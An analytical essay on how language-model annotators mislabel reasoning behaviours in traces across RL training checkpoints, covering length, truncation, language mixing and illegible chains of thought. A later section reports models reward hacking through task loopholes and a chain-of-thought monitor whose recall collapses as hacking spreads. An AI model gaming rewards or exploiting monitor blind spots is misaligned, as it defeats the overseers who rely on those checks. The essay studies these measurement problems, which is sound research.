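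Some evidence also suggests that length does little harm. *An Agentic AI System for Multi-Framework Communication Coding* (2025) tested MOSAIC, a language-model system that labels conversation transcripts. The paper examined whether the number of sentences, words or speaker turns predicted MOSAIC's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. None had a strong negative association with F1, and the choice of codebook (the set of label definitions) mattered more. However, F1 can stay level while recall and the false-positive rate both rise, and the annotated rate would then rise even if the behaviour had not changed. Conversations may also be easier to follow than thousands of tokens of algebra.

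An annotator's accuracy may also depend on where a behaviour occurs in the trace. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) used a language model to find hallucinations in the traces of multi-agent systems doing industrial tasks. The annotator's overall recall was 92.2% and its precision 79.7%, but it tended to detect hallucinations better in later steps, probably because it had more context by then. If this also holds for verification, a model that learned to check its plan at the start instead of its answer at the end would become harder to annotate, even if its traces got no longer.

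### Outputs that run on or stop short

Traces from the start of training can be strange in ways that later ones aren't. Zeng and colleagues started from base models, which have learned to continue text but often not to answer a question and stop. Early in training, some of these models wrote irrelevant material or continued until they reached the length limit. Before training, DeepSeek-Math-7B responded to a question about the angle between two lines by writing that it didn't know what "the set of points" meant. On another problem, it produced stray formatting and a short list of multiples.

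An annotator has little to mark in such responses, correctly or incorrectly. After training, the model answers the same problems with a page of worked mathematics, which contains more real behaviours and more sentences that an annotator could mistake for them. A measured rise from a very low starting point is therefore likely to include both real behaviours and annotation errors.

The instructions for handling bad output can also create a trend. Liu and colleagues instruct GPT-4o-mini to put off-topic, incoherent or overly repetitive responses in category 0, and to check the rest for self-reflection, which is category 2. Later in the same prompt, they instruct it to put any response with self-reflection in category 2, regardless of quality. A response that checks its answer and then repeats itself fits both instructions. If GPT-4o-mini tends to choose category 0 for such responses, their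 self-reflection goes uncounted until the model being trained learns to end its responses before repeating itself. Researchers who used this prompt across checkpoints could then see measured self-reflection rise because repetition had fallen.

A trace that reaches the length limit is cut off before its ending, where a model usually checks its final answer. Suppose a model checks its answer at the end of every trace it finishes, but 20% of its traces reach the limit at an early checkpoint and 2% do at a late one. The share of traces with a final check then rises from 80% to 98%. Even a perfect annotator would report this rise, because the traces really did change, but they changed because the model finished more often, not because it became more inclined to check.

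Zeng and colleagues track this share of cut-off outputs, which they call the clip ratio. It stayed below 5% for most of their models, so truncation probably explains little of what they saw in those runs. Gandhi and colleagues set a much tighter limit of 1,024 tokens per trace and don't report how many traces reached it. They also limited replies from their annotator, GPT-4o-mini, to 512 tokens. If it listed each instance before giving a total, its reply for a trace with many instances could be cut off before the total.

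### When training makes traces shorter

Some researchers train models to write less, which should reverse the effects of length. *AALC* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) added a reward for short responses that takes effect once the model's validation accuracy nears a target. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average response shrank from 578 tokens to 288, while its accuracy rose from 62% to 74%. GPT-4o labelled the responses during training, using the prompt from Zeng and colleagues, and all four behaviours became less frequent as the responses got shorter. Li and colleagues conclude that the model became efficient mainly by dropping redundant reasoning.

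Their examples suggest that the model trained for brevity also dropped wording an annotator might depend on. One problem asks how many vertical asymptotes a graph has. A model trained only for correct answers begins by saying that, to determine the number, it needs to find where the denominator is zero. The model trained for brevity writes only that the asymptotes are where the denominator is zero. Both then factor the denominator and find the same two values. GPT-4o's prompt includes "To solve this, we first need to" as an example of subgoal setting. That phrase resembles the opening of the longer response but nothing in the shorter one. GPT-4o could easily have marked only the longer response as subgoal setting, although both split the problem in the same way.

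Li and colleagues found that this change in wording happened quickly. At step 30, the model added the first ten positive even numbers by describing the sequence, defining its variables and applying a formula. By step 60, it wrote only the arithmetic. They call this a loss of interpretability but don't consider whether it affected the behaviour labels.

Shorter traces also give the annotator fewer steps to mark falsely. If traces went from 100 steps to 20 in the earlier example, the false-positive rate would fall from 18.1% to 3.9%, and by about as much for any behaviour with a similar q. We would then expect all four lines to fall together. But we would expect the same if the model really had stopped doing unnecessary work, which is plausible for responses half as long. We can't tell from the chart how much each explanation contributed.

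In the same paper, GPT-4o and human graders compared pairs of responses from the brevity-trained models and other models. Humans favoured the brevity-trained models more often than GPT-4o did in all eight comparisons, by between 5 and 13 percentage points. Li and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-4o prefers longer responses, even though they prompted it to reward conciseness. The human graders may have preferred short answers, so the gap alone doesn't prove that GPT-4o was wrong. Choosing the better response is also a different task from labelling behaviours. Still, the gap suggests that GPT-4o's judgements may depend on length in a way that human judgements don't.

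*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* describes a more selective decline. One of its brevity rewards cut a small model's average response on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from about 16,000 tokens to about 5,300. Backtracking's share of the behaviours that GPT-4.1-mini found fell from over 30% to just above 10%. The paper reports that the shares of verification and enumeration stayed stable and that subgoal setting rose slightly. Since the shares add up to 100%, most of the roughly 20 points that backtracking lost must have gone to behaviours outside these four.

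A share of all labels is less sensitive to some errors than a share of traces. If GPT-4.1-mini had begun to miss the same fraction of every behaviour, each behaviour's share of the labels would not have changed. A general loss of recall therefore can't explain the fall in backtracking, but a loss of recall specific to backtracking could.

The paper also counts seven words and phrases associated with reconsidering, such as "wait" and "alternatively". They became rarer per token as responses shortened, which a change in length alone would not cause. Two methods therefore suggest that backtracking declined, and I would be surprised if none of the decline were real.

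The two methods are not fully independent, though. If GPT-4.1-mini partly relies on words like "wait" to recognise backtracking, both methods would show a decline in backtracking when a model still changes course but stops using those words.

### Missed checks or a more generous annotator?

Keywords stayed rare in DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses while GPT-4o's labels became more frequent. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the keyword search failed to detect real behaviour. GPT-4o may instead have marked more generously as the model's writing became more fluent, or both may have happened in the same run.

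A keyword search misses any wording that isn't on its list. Liu and colleagues searched 40,000 responses from base models for 15 terms and found that the terms used varied by model family. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "re-examine" and "verify again", which never appeared in the DeepSeek models' responses, while Llama models tended to write "think again". A fixed list therefore has different recall for different models, and could have different recall for two checkpoints of the same model if training changes its vocabulary.

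Keywords also produce false positives. Liu and colleagues left "wait" and "try again" off their list for this reason, though Zeng and colleagues included both. Even the stricter list flagged a response that told the reader to increase k and "check again", which was the next step of a search. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the keyword search with GPT-4o-mini's labels, so that each method could filter out the other's mistakes. If a response has to pass both, false positives should fall, but checks that contain no keywords will not be counted.

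One of the printed responses from DeepSeek-Math-7B supports Zeng and colleagues' conclusion well. The trained model finds two possible factorizations of an expression, multiplies each one out, and rejects the one that doesn't match. The model is checking its work here, but the response contains none of their seven keywords.

Other examples in the paper are weaker. Besides the doubtful dot-product example, the paper presents a response that tests whether certain numbers are prime as explicit verification, because it contains the words "Let's check". But the problem asks how many of those numbers are prime in a row, so testing them is part of solving it. The backtracking example is real, but the paper cites it as a response that the seven keywords would miss, even though it includes the phrase "Let's try again" and "try again" is one of the keywords.

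The prompt may also encourage generous marking. It instructs GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize" beneficial behaviours, including ones the prompt doesn't list. It also requires an example from the response for each behaviour and allows an empty list, which should prevent some invented marks. But it gives no examples of text that looks like verification and isn't. GPT-4o therefore has to decide borderline cases itself, and a fluent solution has more of them than a confused one.

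Reasoning text can strongly sway a judge, as a related task shows. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had models judge answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of answers when it saw only the answer and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning. The paper's figures for wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers imply that recall rose from about 76% to 99% and the false-positive rate from about 57% to 91%, so J fell from about 0.19 to 0.08. Qwen3-8B is much smaller than GPT-4o and was judging whether answers were true, so these numbers don't carry over to behaviour labels, but the direction of the effect is still a reason for concern.

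Length alone could also produce a rise like the one in the chart. Suppose 5% of responses contain a check throughout training, recall stays at 80%, and the false-positive rate starts at 6%. If false marks accumulate as in the earlier formula, a fourfold increase in length, about the increase seen in DeepSeek-Math-7B, raises the false-positive rate to 22% and the annotated rate from about 10% to 25%. Zeng and colleagues report that verification and enumeration became three to four times as common in this model and two others, closely following the length of finished responses. They take this as a sign that the models were reasoning differently, but annotation errors that grow with length would follow response length just as closely.

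Two of their other results are evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. Mistral-7B-v0.1 often wrote very long responses, but they were incoherent, and GPT-4o found few behaviours in them. So GPT-4o doesn't mark behaviours in long text unless the text at least resembles reasoning. Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B also wrote longer responses as training went on, but their labels changed little. This is weaker evidence, because their responses grew slowly and many already contained the behaviours, which left fewer responses for GPT-4o to mark by mistake.

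Zeng and colleagues' manual review can't distinguish between the two explanations. They read behaviours that GPT-4o had recorded, so they could show that some real checks contain no keywords but couldn't find checks that GPT-4o had missed. They also don't report how many marks they read, what share were wrong, or whether that share differed between early and late checkpoints. Separating the explanations would require a different test, such as changing the style of a response while keeping its behaviours the same.

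Training also changes how often the model is right, and some annotators can tell when it is. *Critique-GRPO* includes the correct answer in the annotator's prompt and has the annotator judge whether each behaviour helped the model reach it. An annotator with this information might be more likely to count a vague remark as verification when the model's answer is right. If so, its false-positive rate would rise with the model's accuracy, and the chart would show verification and success improving together.

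### An annotation mistake or a different behaviour?

In the Countdown experiment, Qwen at first commented on its attempts, for example by writing that 8 × 35 is 280 and that this is too high, but late in training it stopped putting these checks into words. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a late trace might read:

30 − 25 + 3 + 4 = 12
(30 − 25) × 4 + 3 = 23
(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

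Gandhi and colleagues reasonably call this implicit solution checking. The model continues after 12 and 23 and stops at 32, so something in its processing must distinguish the target from the other results. But they also write that verification can be recognised by text that compares a result with the criteria for a solution, and the three lines above contain no such text. The example of verification in their prompt also contains an explicit comparison.

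Leaving this trace unmarked would be correct under the written definition but wrong under a broader one that includes implicit checks. The trace raises the same problem for backtracking, which Gandhi and colleagues define as explicitly revising an approach after finding an error. It contains two failed, abandoned attempts but no mention of an error.

The definition of a behaviour determines what kind of error the annotator makes, and whether the behaviour changed at all. In the table at the start of this discussion, a check counted whether or not the model stated it. The true rate was 30% at both checkpoints, recall fell from 85% to 55%, and the false-positive rate stayed at 5%. If only stated checks count, the same traces and marks give a true rate that falls from 27% to 9%, with recall at 90% at both checkpoints. Marks on unstated checks become false positives, so the false-positive rate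 rises from 6.4% to 13.1%. The annotated rate still falls from 29% to 20%, which understates the real decline under this narrower definition but shows a false decline under the broader one.

Published prompts differ on whether silent checks count as verification. *Critique-GRPO* asks its annotator to count "explicit or implicit" verification steps, so Qwen's silent attempts could count, in which case missing them would be an error. Zeng and colleagues' prompt defines verification as systematically checking intermediate results and doesn't mention silent checks, yet they accept implicit verification in discussing their examples. Human labels can't resolve this unless the labelers have a rule for silent checks. Without one, two careful labelers could label the same late traces differently, which would give two different recall figures for the annotator.

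## What do mixed languages and hard-to-read reasoning do to an annotator?

Training can change the language of a trace as well as its length and wording. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that the reasoning of its model R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. When DeepSeek trained its next model, R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a test of this reward on a smaller model. Language consistency fell during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward hardly changed mathematics scores and slightly lowered coding scores.

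Rewarding only correct answers can favour mixed languages. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) measured language mixing on English mathematics problems across successive checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The mixing rose from 25% to 100%. Within groups of attempts, mixed-language responses earned higher average rewards than those in one language. GRPO therefore reinforced the mixing whether or not it had helped the model reach the answer.

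In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on Chinese or German showed 0% consistency with their training language, while a model that learned by imitating Chinese solutions kept to Chinese 99.7% of the time. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that language mixing occurs mainly in the reasoning, while final answers tend to stay in the user's language. It also found that mixing increases with task difficulty. People who read only the answers could therefore miss a change that affects most of the text an annotator has to label.

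The language of final answers can drift too. *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) describes a tool-using agent trained to reason in English and reply in the language of the prompt. In early runs, its replies to Korean prompts shifted towards English until the researchers added a penalty. If researchers add such a penalty partway through a run, the language of the traces may change abruptly at that checkpoint, and the annotator's error may change with it.

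### Jose's study and the rerun

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on difficult science questions. GPT-4o graded the legibility of their reasoning, giving higher scores to text that was harder to follow. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters before giving coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was notably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible reasoning, and legibility worsened on harder questions.

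Jose also cut off reasoning where it became illegible and made the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible part contributed to the answers. But cutting any long solution short would probably lower accuracy somewhat, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the illegible text.

The R1 results depended heavily on which company hosted the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different provider. R1's average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to about 2.3. No response scored above 5, whereas 29% of responses in the original paper had scored at least 7. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29%. Jose replied that the evidence of a bad server setup was convincing and that some of the paper's claims lacked good support. He added that the grader had given inflated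 scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

The same fault could produce a false trend over training. If researchers run an early checkpoint on one server and a later one on another, the fault may fill the later traces with random words that training did not cause. The annotator's error would then change between the checkpoints because of the software.

### Readability over a training run

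*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes an attempt to make models' reasoning illegible. Researchers in SPAR, an AI safety mentoring programme, took two small models that had learned from R1's outputs and trained them further on mathematics. They varied the sampling temperature (how often a model picks unlikely words), the pressure to stay close to the starting model, and the number of tokens allowed per response.

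At a temperature of 1.5 with an added reward for unpredictable text, the smaller model wrote more and more strange tokens while its accuracy held steady or rose. At 1.3, or without the added reward, the researchers saw little or no strange text on grade-school problems. One trace, about saving up for a phone, contains scraps of code, emoji and words in several languages, but the arithmetic between them is complete and correct. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to ignore the gibberish and still wrote the reasoning it needed in plain English.

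Training usually includes a penalty, based on KL divergence, that keeps a model close to its starting point. When the researchers reversed the penalty to reward distance, models often solved the problem normally and then repeated meaningless characters for hundreds of tokens. At a low temperature of 0.3, the models often remained fully legible even with this reward.

With a tight budget of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped calculating and wrote short filler statements instead of compressing its reasoning into a form that still worked. Asked how far one runner beats another, it wrote that the speeds and the time difference were known, then gave the wrong answer, 14 metres. A commenter on the project reported that when he instead rewarded a model for writing more than it otherwise would, its reasoning filled with strange language, but he had deleted the logs and could show only one example.

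These are small models under deliberately unusual pressures. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (*Monitorability Is Trainable*, 2026) measured a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, while training it to write shorter reasoning. A judge model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The table gives the average geometric mean of the two ratings on three sets of questions.

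| Training steps | GPQA-Diamond | AIME | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.794 | 3.869 | 3.958 |
| 100 | 3.617 | 3.734 | 3.910 |
| 200 | 3.480 | 3.628 | 3.872 |

The scores fall steadily on all three sets, though they stay high. The score combines ratings of legibility and coverage, so the fall could come from either. If every trace stayed perfectly legible, coverage on GPQA-Diamond would have fallen from about 3.6 to about 3.0, which would mean the model was leaving out steps but still writing clearly. An annotator can misread an obscure step, but a step the model never wrote raises the same question of definition as silent checks.

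Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, offer a theory of why traces drift. They compare the distribution of text that people would write for a prompt x, P(·|x), with the model's distribution, π(·|x), and define language drift as the average divergence over prompts:

LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ) ]

The divergence D_KL is large when the model gives very low probability to text that people write. Fine-tuning on fixed examples limits drift because the model has to keep imitating those examples. Reinforcement learning that scores only the answer doesn't, because the model can change its reasoning text in any way that doesn't make its answers worse.

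The proof shows only what training permits, and large drift doesn't have to make text unreadable. A model that wrote every solution in the same clear English pattern would give almost no probability to the many other ways people write, so its drift could be very high even though any annotator could read its text. A more useful finding for annotators is Sullivan and Koller's evidence that separate runs from the same model and data develop different linguistic habits, so an annotator's error rates on one run may not apply to the next.

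### Four effects on the labels

An annotator may miss a behaviour written in another language because it reads that language less well or because its prompt gives only English cues. If the model writes the Chinese for "wait", the annotator has to connect this with the English word in its instructions. These misses lower recall, so the measured rate falls, or rises less than it should, as the model mixes languages more.

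The effect could be small. Suppose an annotator has 80% recall on single-language traces and 70% on mixed ones. If the mixed share of traces containing a behaviour rises from 25% to 100%, average recall falls by 7.5 points. For a behaviour in 40% of traces, the annotated rate falls by 3 points. Large annotator models usually read both English and Chinese well, so the recall gap may be narrower than this. But difficult problems probably produce both more backtracking and more mixing, in which case traces with backtracking would be more mixed than average.

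A model may compress its notation, shortening "8 × 35 is 280, which is too high" to "280 ✗". An annotator that treats the symbol as stray formatting will miss the check, so recall falls and the chart shows a false decline in checking. Unusual shorthand in words can have the same effect. Sullivan and Koller cite a sentence in the style of Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated", which means only owners can merge.

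When a trace contains nonsense, an annotator can mistake a jumble of unrelated words for hesitation, or an abrupt break in the text for a change of approach. Both mistakes would raise the false-positive rate for backtracking and create a false rise in its annotated rate. For example, nonsense might spread from none of the traces to 30% of them, with a false-positive rate of 20% in those traces and 5% elsewhere. The average false-positive rate would then rise by 4.5 points, and the annotated rate of a behaviour present in 10% of traces would rise by about 4 points.

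Verification could show a false rise too. In one SPAR trace, the model rewarded for distance from its starting point adds up some hours correctly, then restates its answer repeatedly. The repetitions, which soon turn into strings of symbols, include a remark that the output "matches result" and the words "Yep matches". An annotator could easily mark these as checks, although the model has not tested anything.

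Nonsense can also lower recall in the same run. The SPAR researchers noticed that strange tokens occasionally replaced the signposting at the start of a step. If such a token replaces "wait" or "let me check", the behaviour is harder for an annotator to recognise. The false trend is upward if the extra false marks outnumber the extra misses, as they probably do for a rare behaviour.

**Failed annotations.** An annotator may refuse to label a trace, run out of room, or copy stray brackets and quotation marks into its reply so that the script can't read it. If the script records every failure as "absent", and failures are unrelated to the behaviour, the rate on the chart is:

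p_reported = (1 − m)·p

where m is the share of traces for which annotation fails. Both recall and the false-positive rate shrink by the factor 1 − m. If failures rise from 2% to 15% of traces while p stays at 40%, the reported rate falls from 39.2% to 34%. Every other behaviour falls by the same proportion, so a chart on which all the lines decline together may reflect a broken script.

Excluding the failed traces solves this only when failures are unrelated to the behaviour. Long traces with many changes of direction may be the most likely to fail. If so, the remaining traces contain less backtracking than the full set, and the line still falls as failures become more common. Researchers can at least report m at each checkpoint, which requires no human labels.

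### What a legibility score measures

Legibility scores can depend on assumptions about a human reader, so a drop in the score does not necessarily mean that the annotator's labels are less reliable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring method that Anwar and colleagues later adapted. A language model rates legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4, only for traces that reach the right answer. The rubric requires the reasoning to be in the language of the prompt, because Emmons and colleagues assume that the reader wrote the prompt and has no translation tool.

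One of their examples is a question in English about the longest side of a right triangle. A complete and correct derivation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The low legibility score makes sense for their purpose, since they think unexpected switches of language should alert a monitor. But an annotator that reads German would have no trouble labelling the trace. If training moved a model from English to German, the legibility score would fall sharply while the annotator's error might not change.

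The SPAR score has a similar limitation. Its prompt asks the judge, Grok 4 Fast, to consider whether the text is in English, uses standard words and has an appropriate length. Clear but terse reasoning can therefore lose points. A trace can also score badly because part of it is gibberish, even if the behaviour in question appears in plain words elsewhere, as the correct arithmetic does in the phone example.

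A high legibility score doesn't guarantee correct labels either. The 50-token trace about the runners consists of short, grammatical sentences, but an annotator might mark its list of "known" facts as subgoal setting when the model was only using up its budget. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, the model finds the right length, writes "Oh, wait, that's wrong", and applies an invented law of triangles. This trace gets the highest legibility score, but annotators could still disagree about whether abandoning a correct method counts as backtracking.

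Emmons and colleagues checked their scorer mainly on reasoning they had damaged themselves. They encoded it in Base64, rewrote it in a fictional language, replaced words with nonsense and switched languages every few words. Legibility scores dropped from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%. The scorer therefore detects severe damage, but drift during training may be much subtler, such as a familiar word taking on a new meaning. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know all the ways in which real traces become illegible, and that the scorer has not yet been tested through extensive use during training.

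The scorer's errors can also depend on which model's output it reads. When Emmons and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, Qwen3 235B's legibility score fell from 97.3% to 93.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's own score hardly changed. The gap between the two models' scores more than doubled, although the rubric was the same.

They gave R1 a legibility of 99.2%, which fits nostalgebraist's rerun much better than Jose's original result. But they scored only correct answers, and about 70% of the highly illegible responses in Jose's R1 data were wrong, so their method would have excluded most of those responses. The restriction also matters for trends, because the set of correctly solved problems grows over a training run and usually comes to include harder ones. A legibility score based on correct answers could therefore fall because the model now solves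 problems that call for more tangled reasoning, even if its writing on each problem stays the same.

### Would a stronger annotator solve the problem?

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how well small models can use the reasoning of larger ones. They cut correct traces at many points, gave the opening part to a small model, and recorded how often it went on to the right answer. Their measure, transfer utility, is the average success rate over all the cut points. Among 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came 11th on transfer utility. But the reasoning of more accurate models isn't always harder for a weak reader to use. The rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was only weakly negative (−0.39), and Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate models, came first on transfer utility.

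Roytburg and colleagues also had small models judge whether a trace was correct, which is closer to annotation. On mathematics problems with inserted errors, the judge Phi-3-Mini had higher precision (rank correlation 0.90) and recall (0.62) on traces from models with higher transfer utility. On logic questions from law school admission tests, precision rose with transfer utility but recall did not. On graduate science questions, no relationship remained after they adjusted for length, probably because the small judges lacked the scientific knowledge to spot errors, however clear the text was.

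A stronger annotator should therefore help when the obstacle is knowledge or an unfamiliar language, but it may not remove the differences between one model's writing and another's. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their test with stronger readers on some of the problems and got similar rankings of the 12 models, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.93. Rankings don't measure the size of the gaps, though, and a smaller gap in error between checkpoints would be an improvement.

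Their paper also directly tests a backtracking annotator, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two people labelled 60 traces between them. The annotator agreed with the human labels fairly well on whether a trace contained any backtracking (Cohen's κ of 0.71) but poorly on exactly how many times it occurred (0.23). The share of traces with backtracking would therefore be safer to plot than the mean count. Roytburg and colleagues report agreement for each set of questions but not for each of the 12 models, so readers can't tell whether the annotator labels some models' traces less accurately than others'.

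Of three Gemini models compared as annotators, the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed least with the other two on how much backtracking each trace contained. On mathematics, its rank correlation with the consensus of the other two was 0.61, compared with 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest model may have been wrong more often, or the two older ones may share mistakes that it avoids. The human labels were compared only with Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so they don't show which explanation is right. Either way, researchers who upgrade their annotator partway through a run without relabelling the earlier checkpoints could mistake the effect of the upgrade for a change in the model being trained.

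A more capable annotator can also infer steps that the model never wrote down. Emmons and colleagues point out that a scorer's own ability affects which steps it thinks a model can skip. When Qwen writes Countdown arithmetic without comments, a strong annotator may infer that the model compared each result with the target and label this as verification. If the definition counts only stated checks, these labels are false positives, and they could become more common as training removes explanations from the traces.

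## How large are these shifts where they have been measured?

A literature search found no study that directly measures how annotation error changes across checkpoints of a reinforcement-learning run, though it may have missed one. Such a study would have people label a sample of traces from several checkpoints of one run, then use those labels to calculate the annotator's recall and false-positive rate for a behaviour at each checkpoint. Without this, nobody seems to know how large the shift is in a typical chart of verification or backtracking.

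The existing evidence is indirect. The most relevant comes from a monitor whose accuracy researchers tracked through training. Studies of judges that read different models' answers are less relevant, and studies of language models that label political texts and interviews are the least relevant.

Researchers usually check behaviour annotators only once, on all the text together. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make it use a chosen reasoning strategy. Three people compared 200 altered outputs with unaltered ones and decided whether the altered output showed the strategy more explicitly. Judge models agreed with them in 75% of cases for procedural planning, 83% for backtracking and 85% for verification. Tracking a behaviour over training is harder, because the behaviour can become more common while the model writes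 it less explicitly.

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares four annotators with one another. GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a keyword search each sorted single reasoning steps into reflection, backtracking and everything else. Every pair agreed on more than 85% of steps, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o agreed on about 94%. But two annotators who each marked 5% of steps as backtracking, and never marked the same step, would still agree on 90%. Li and colleagues prefer GPT-4o to keyword matching because it can recognise reasoning that has no explicit textual cue. That is a good reason to expect higher recall, but recall could still have changed while the responses halved in length.

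*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) comes closer in design, since it scores the same training steps with two judges. But one of those judges also supplied the reward, so the model was trained to raise that judge's scores. The gap between the two curves therefore includes the effects of exploiting that judge, which wouldn't arise with an annotator that has no influence on training.

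### A monitor's accuracy during training

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned the reward without the intended work. They call using the loophole "hacking". A monitor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read the task and the model's reasoning and decided whether the model was hacking. In some runs the reward depended only on the task, so the monitor was like a behaviour annotator whose model and prompt stay fixed while the model it reads changes.

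In the programming task, the reward depended on two tests that the model could see, and a hack passed those but failed a third, hidden test. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted the correct answer or any negative number. The third task was to translate mathematical statements into Lean 4, a formal language that a computer can check. The reward required only that the translation compile, so a trivial statement with none of the original meaning would earn it.

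The table gives the results at the end of training. The first two columns of figures come from the paper, and the recall ranges are calculated from them.

| Task and trained model | Hacking rate | Monitor accuracy | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Qwen2.5-7B | 95.7% | 92.5% | 92–97% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1% | 31.9% | 31–32% |
| Lean 4, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 85.1% | 16.0% | 1–19% |
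| Lean 4, Gemma-4-12B | 83.2% | 17.1% | 0–21% |

Accuracy is the share of hacks that the monitor marks plus the share of other traces that it leaves alone, each weighted by how common it is:

accuracy = θ·Se + (1 − θ)·(1 − f)

where θ is now the hacking rate. Since f must lie between 0 and 1, accuracy and θ together limit what recall can be. The limits are tight when nearly every trace is a hack. The calculation assumes that both published figures use the same definition of a hack.

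The monitor's final recall was above 90% on programming, about a third on mathematics and at most a fifth on Lean 4. Anwar and colleagues describe sharp drops in accuracy during training on the last two tasks. The size of any shift therefore depends heavily on the task, and an annotator that is accurate on one kind of trace could be inaccurate on another, even if both come from training the same starting model.

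For Gemma, the monitor's accuracy fell from 73.5% in the first 20 batches of training attempts to 17.1% in the last 20, while the hacking rate rose from 5.6% to 83.2%. These figures are averages over three runs.

Accuracy depends on how common hacking is, so the 56-point fall doesn't prove that the monitor became much worse at reading the traces. Early in training, when 94% of traces contained no hack, accuracy mostly reflected the false-positive rate, but late in training it mostly reflected recall. An unchanging monitor with poor recall would look accurate at first and inaccurate later.

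The table below shows two sets of error rates that reproduce the published figures. In the first, neither error rate changes. In the second, recall starts at an assumed 80% and then falls. The lower rows split the change in the annotated rate into its three parts, in percentage points.

| | Constant error | Falling recall |
|---|---|---|
| True rate θ | 5.6% → 83.2% | 5.6% → 83.2% |
| Monitor accuracy | 73.5% → 17.1% | 73.5% → 17.1% |
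| Recall Se | 4.9% → 4.9% | 80.0% → 5.8% |
| False-positive rate f | 22.4% → 22.4% | 26.9% → 26.9% |
| Annotated rate p | 21.4% → 7.8% | 29.9% → 9.3% |
| J̄·Δθ | −13.6 | +12.4 |
| θ̄·ΔSe | 0 | −33.0 |
| (1 − θ̄)·Δf | 0 | 0 |
| Δp | −13.6 | −20.6 |

Either way, a chart of the monitor's marks would show hacking falling by more than half, when it had become almost 15 times as common. In the second case, the increase in hacking would raise the line by 12 points, but the loss of recall would lower it by 33.

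Other combinations also fit the published figures, but none gives a chart close to correct. The annotated rate must have been at least 20.9% at the start and at most 33.8% at the end, so it could have risen by at most 13 points, while the true rate rose by 78. Even a 13-point rise would require a monitor that missed every early hack and later flagged every trace without one.

The size of the distortion is therefore well established, but its cause is not. Constant error would require a monitor that was worse than chance from the start, with a J of about −0.18. The monitor could be worse than chance because it and the hacking label used different criteria. The Lean 4 prompt instructed the monitor to look for an intention to produce an unfaithful translation and to excuse honest mistakes. The hacking label covered any translation that compiled but didn't match the original statement. If an early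 model misread a statement and its wrong translation compiled, that translation would count as hacking under the label but as an honest mistake under the prompt.

Another language model judged whether the Lean 4 translations matched, so the "true" rate could contain its own checkpoint-dependent error. Programs supplied the labels for mathematics and programming, so the 31–32% recall on mathematics is more reliable.

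Anwar and colleagues also plot the monitor's false negatives and false positives for a smaller model on the programming task. They say false positives are low mainly because the model hacks in over 90% of cases. This suggests that they count errors as a share of all traces, so false positives could fall just because there were fewer traces without a hack. At each step, dividing false negatives by the number of traces with a hack and false positives by the number without one would give the two error rates that a trend correction needs, though for hacking rather than a reasoning behaviour.

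These numbers carry over only partly to backtracking annotation, because the monitor had to infer something about a final output from the reasoning before it, while a backtracking annotator looks for something in the text it reads. The researchers also designed the tasks so that hacking would spread, and in the mathematics prompt they told the model that negative answers earned higher rewards. A true rate that climbs by 78 points is unusual for a reasoning behaviour, and a recall loss of 74 points, as in the second column, would be very surprising for stated checks. Silent checks are a closer parallel, because the annotator must also infer something the model never wrote.

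### Judges that read different models' answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether judges that detect harmful answers work equally well on different models. It took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and collected answers from Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. People rated 6,642 answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or higher counted as harmful. The paper compared these human labels with the verdicts of four widely used judges.

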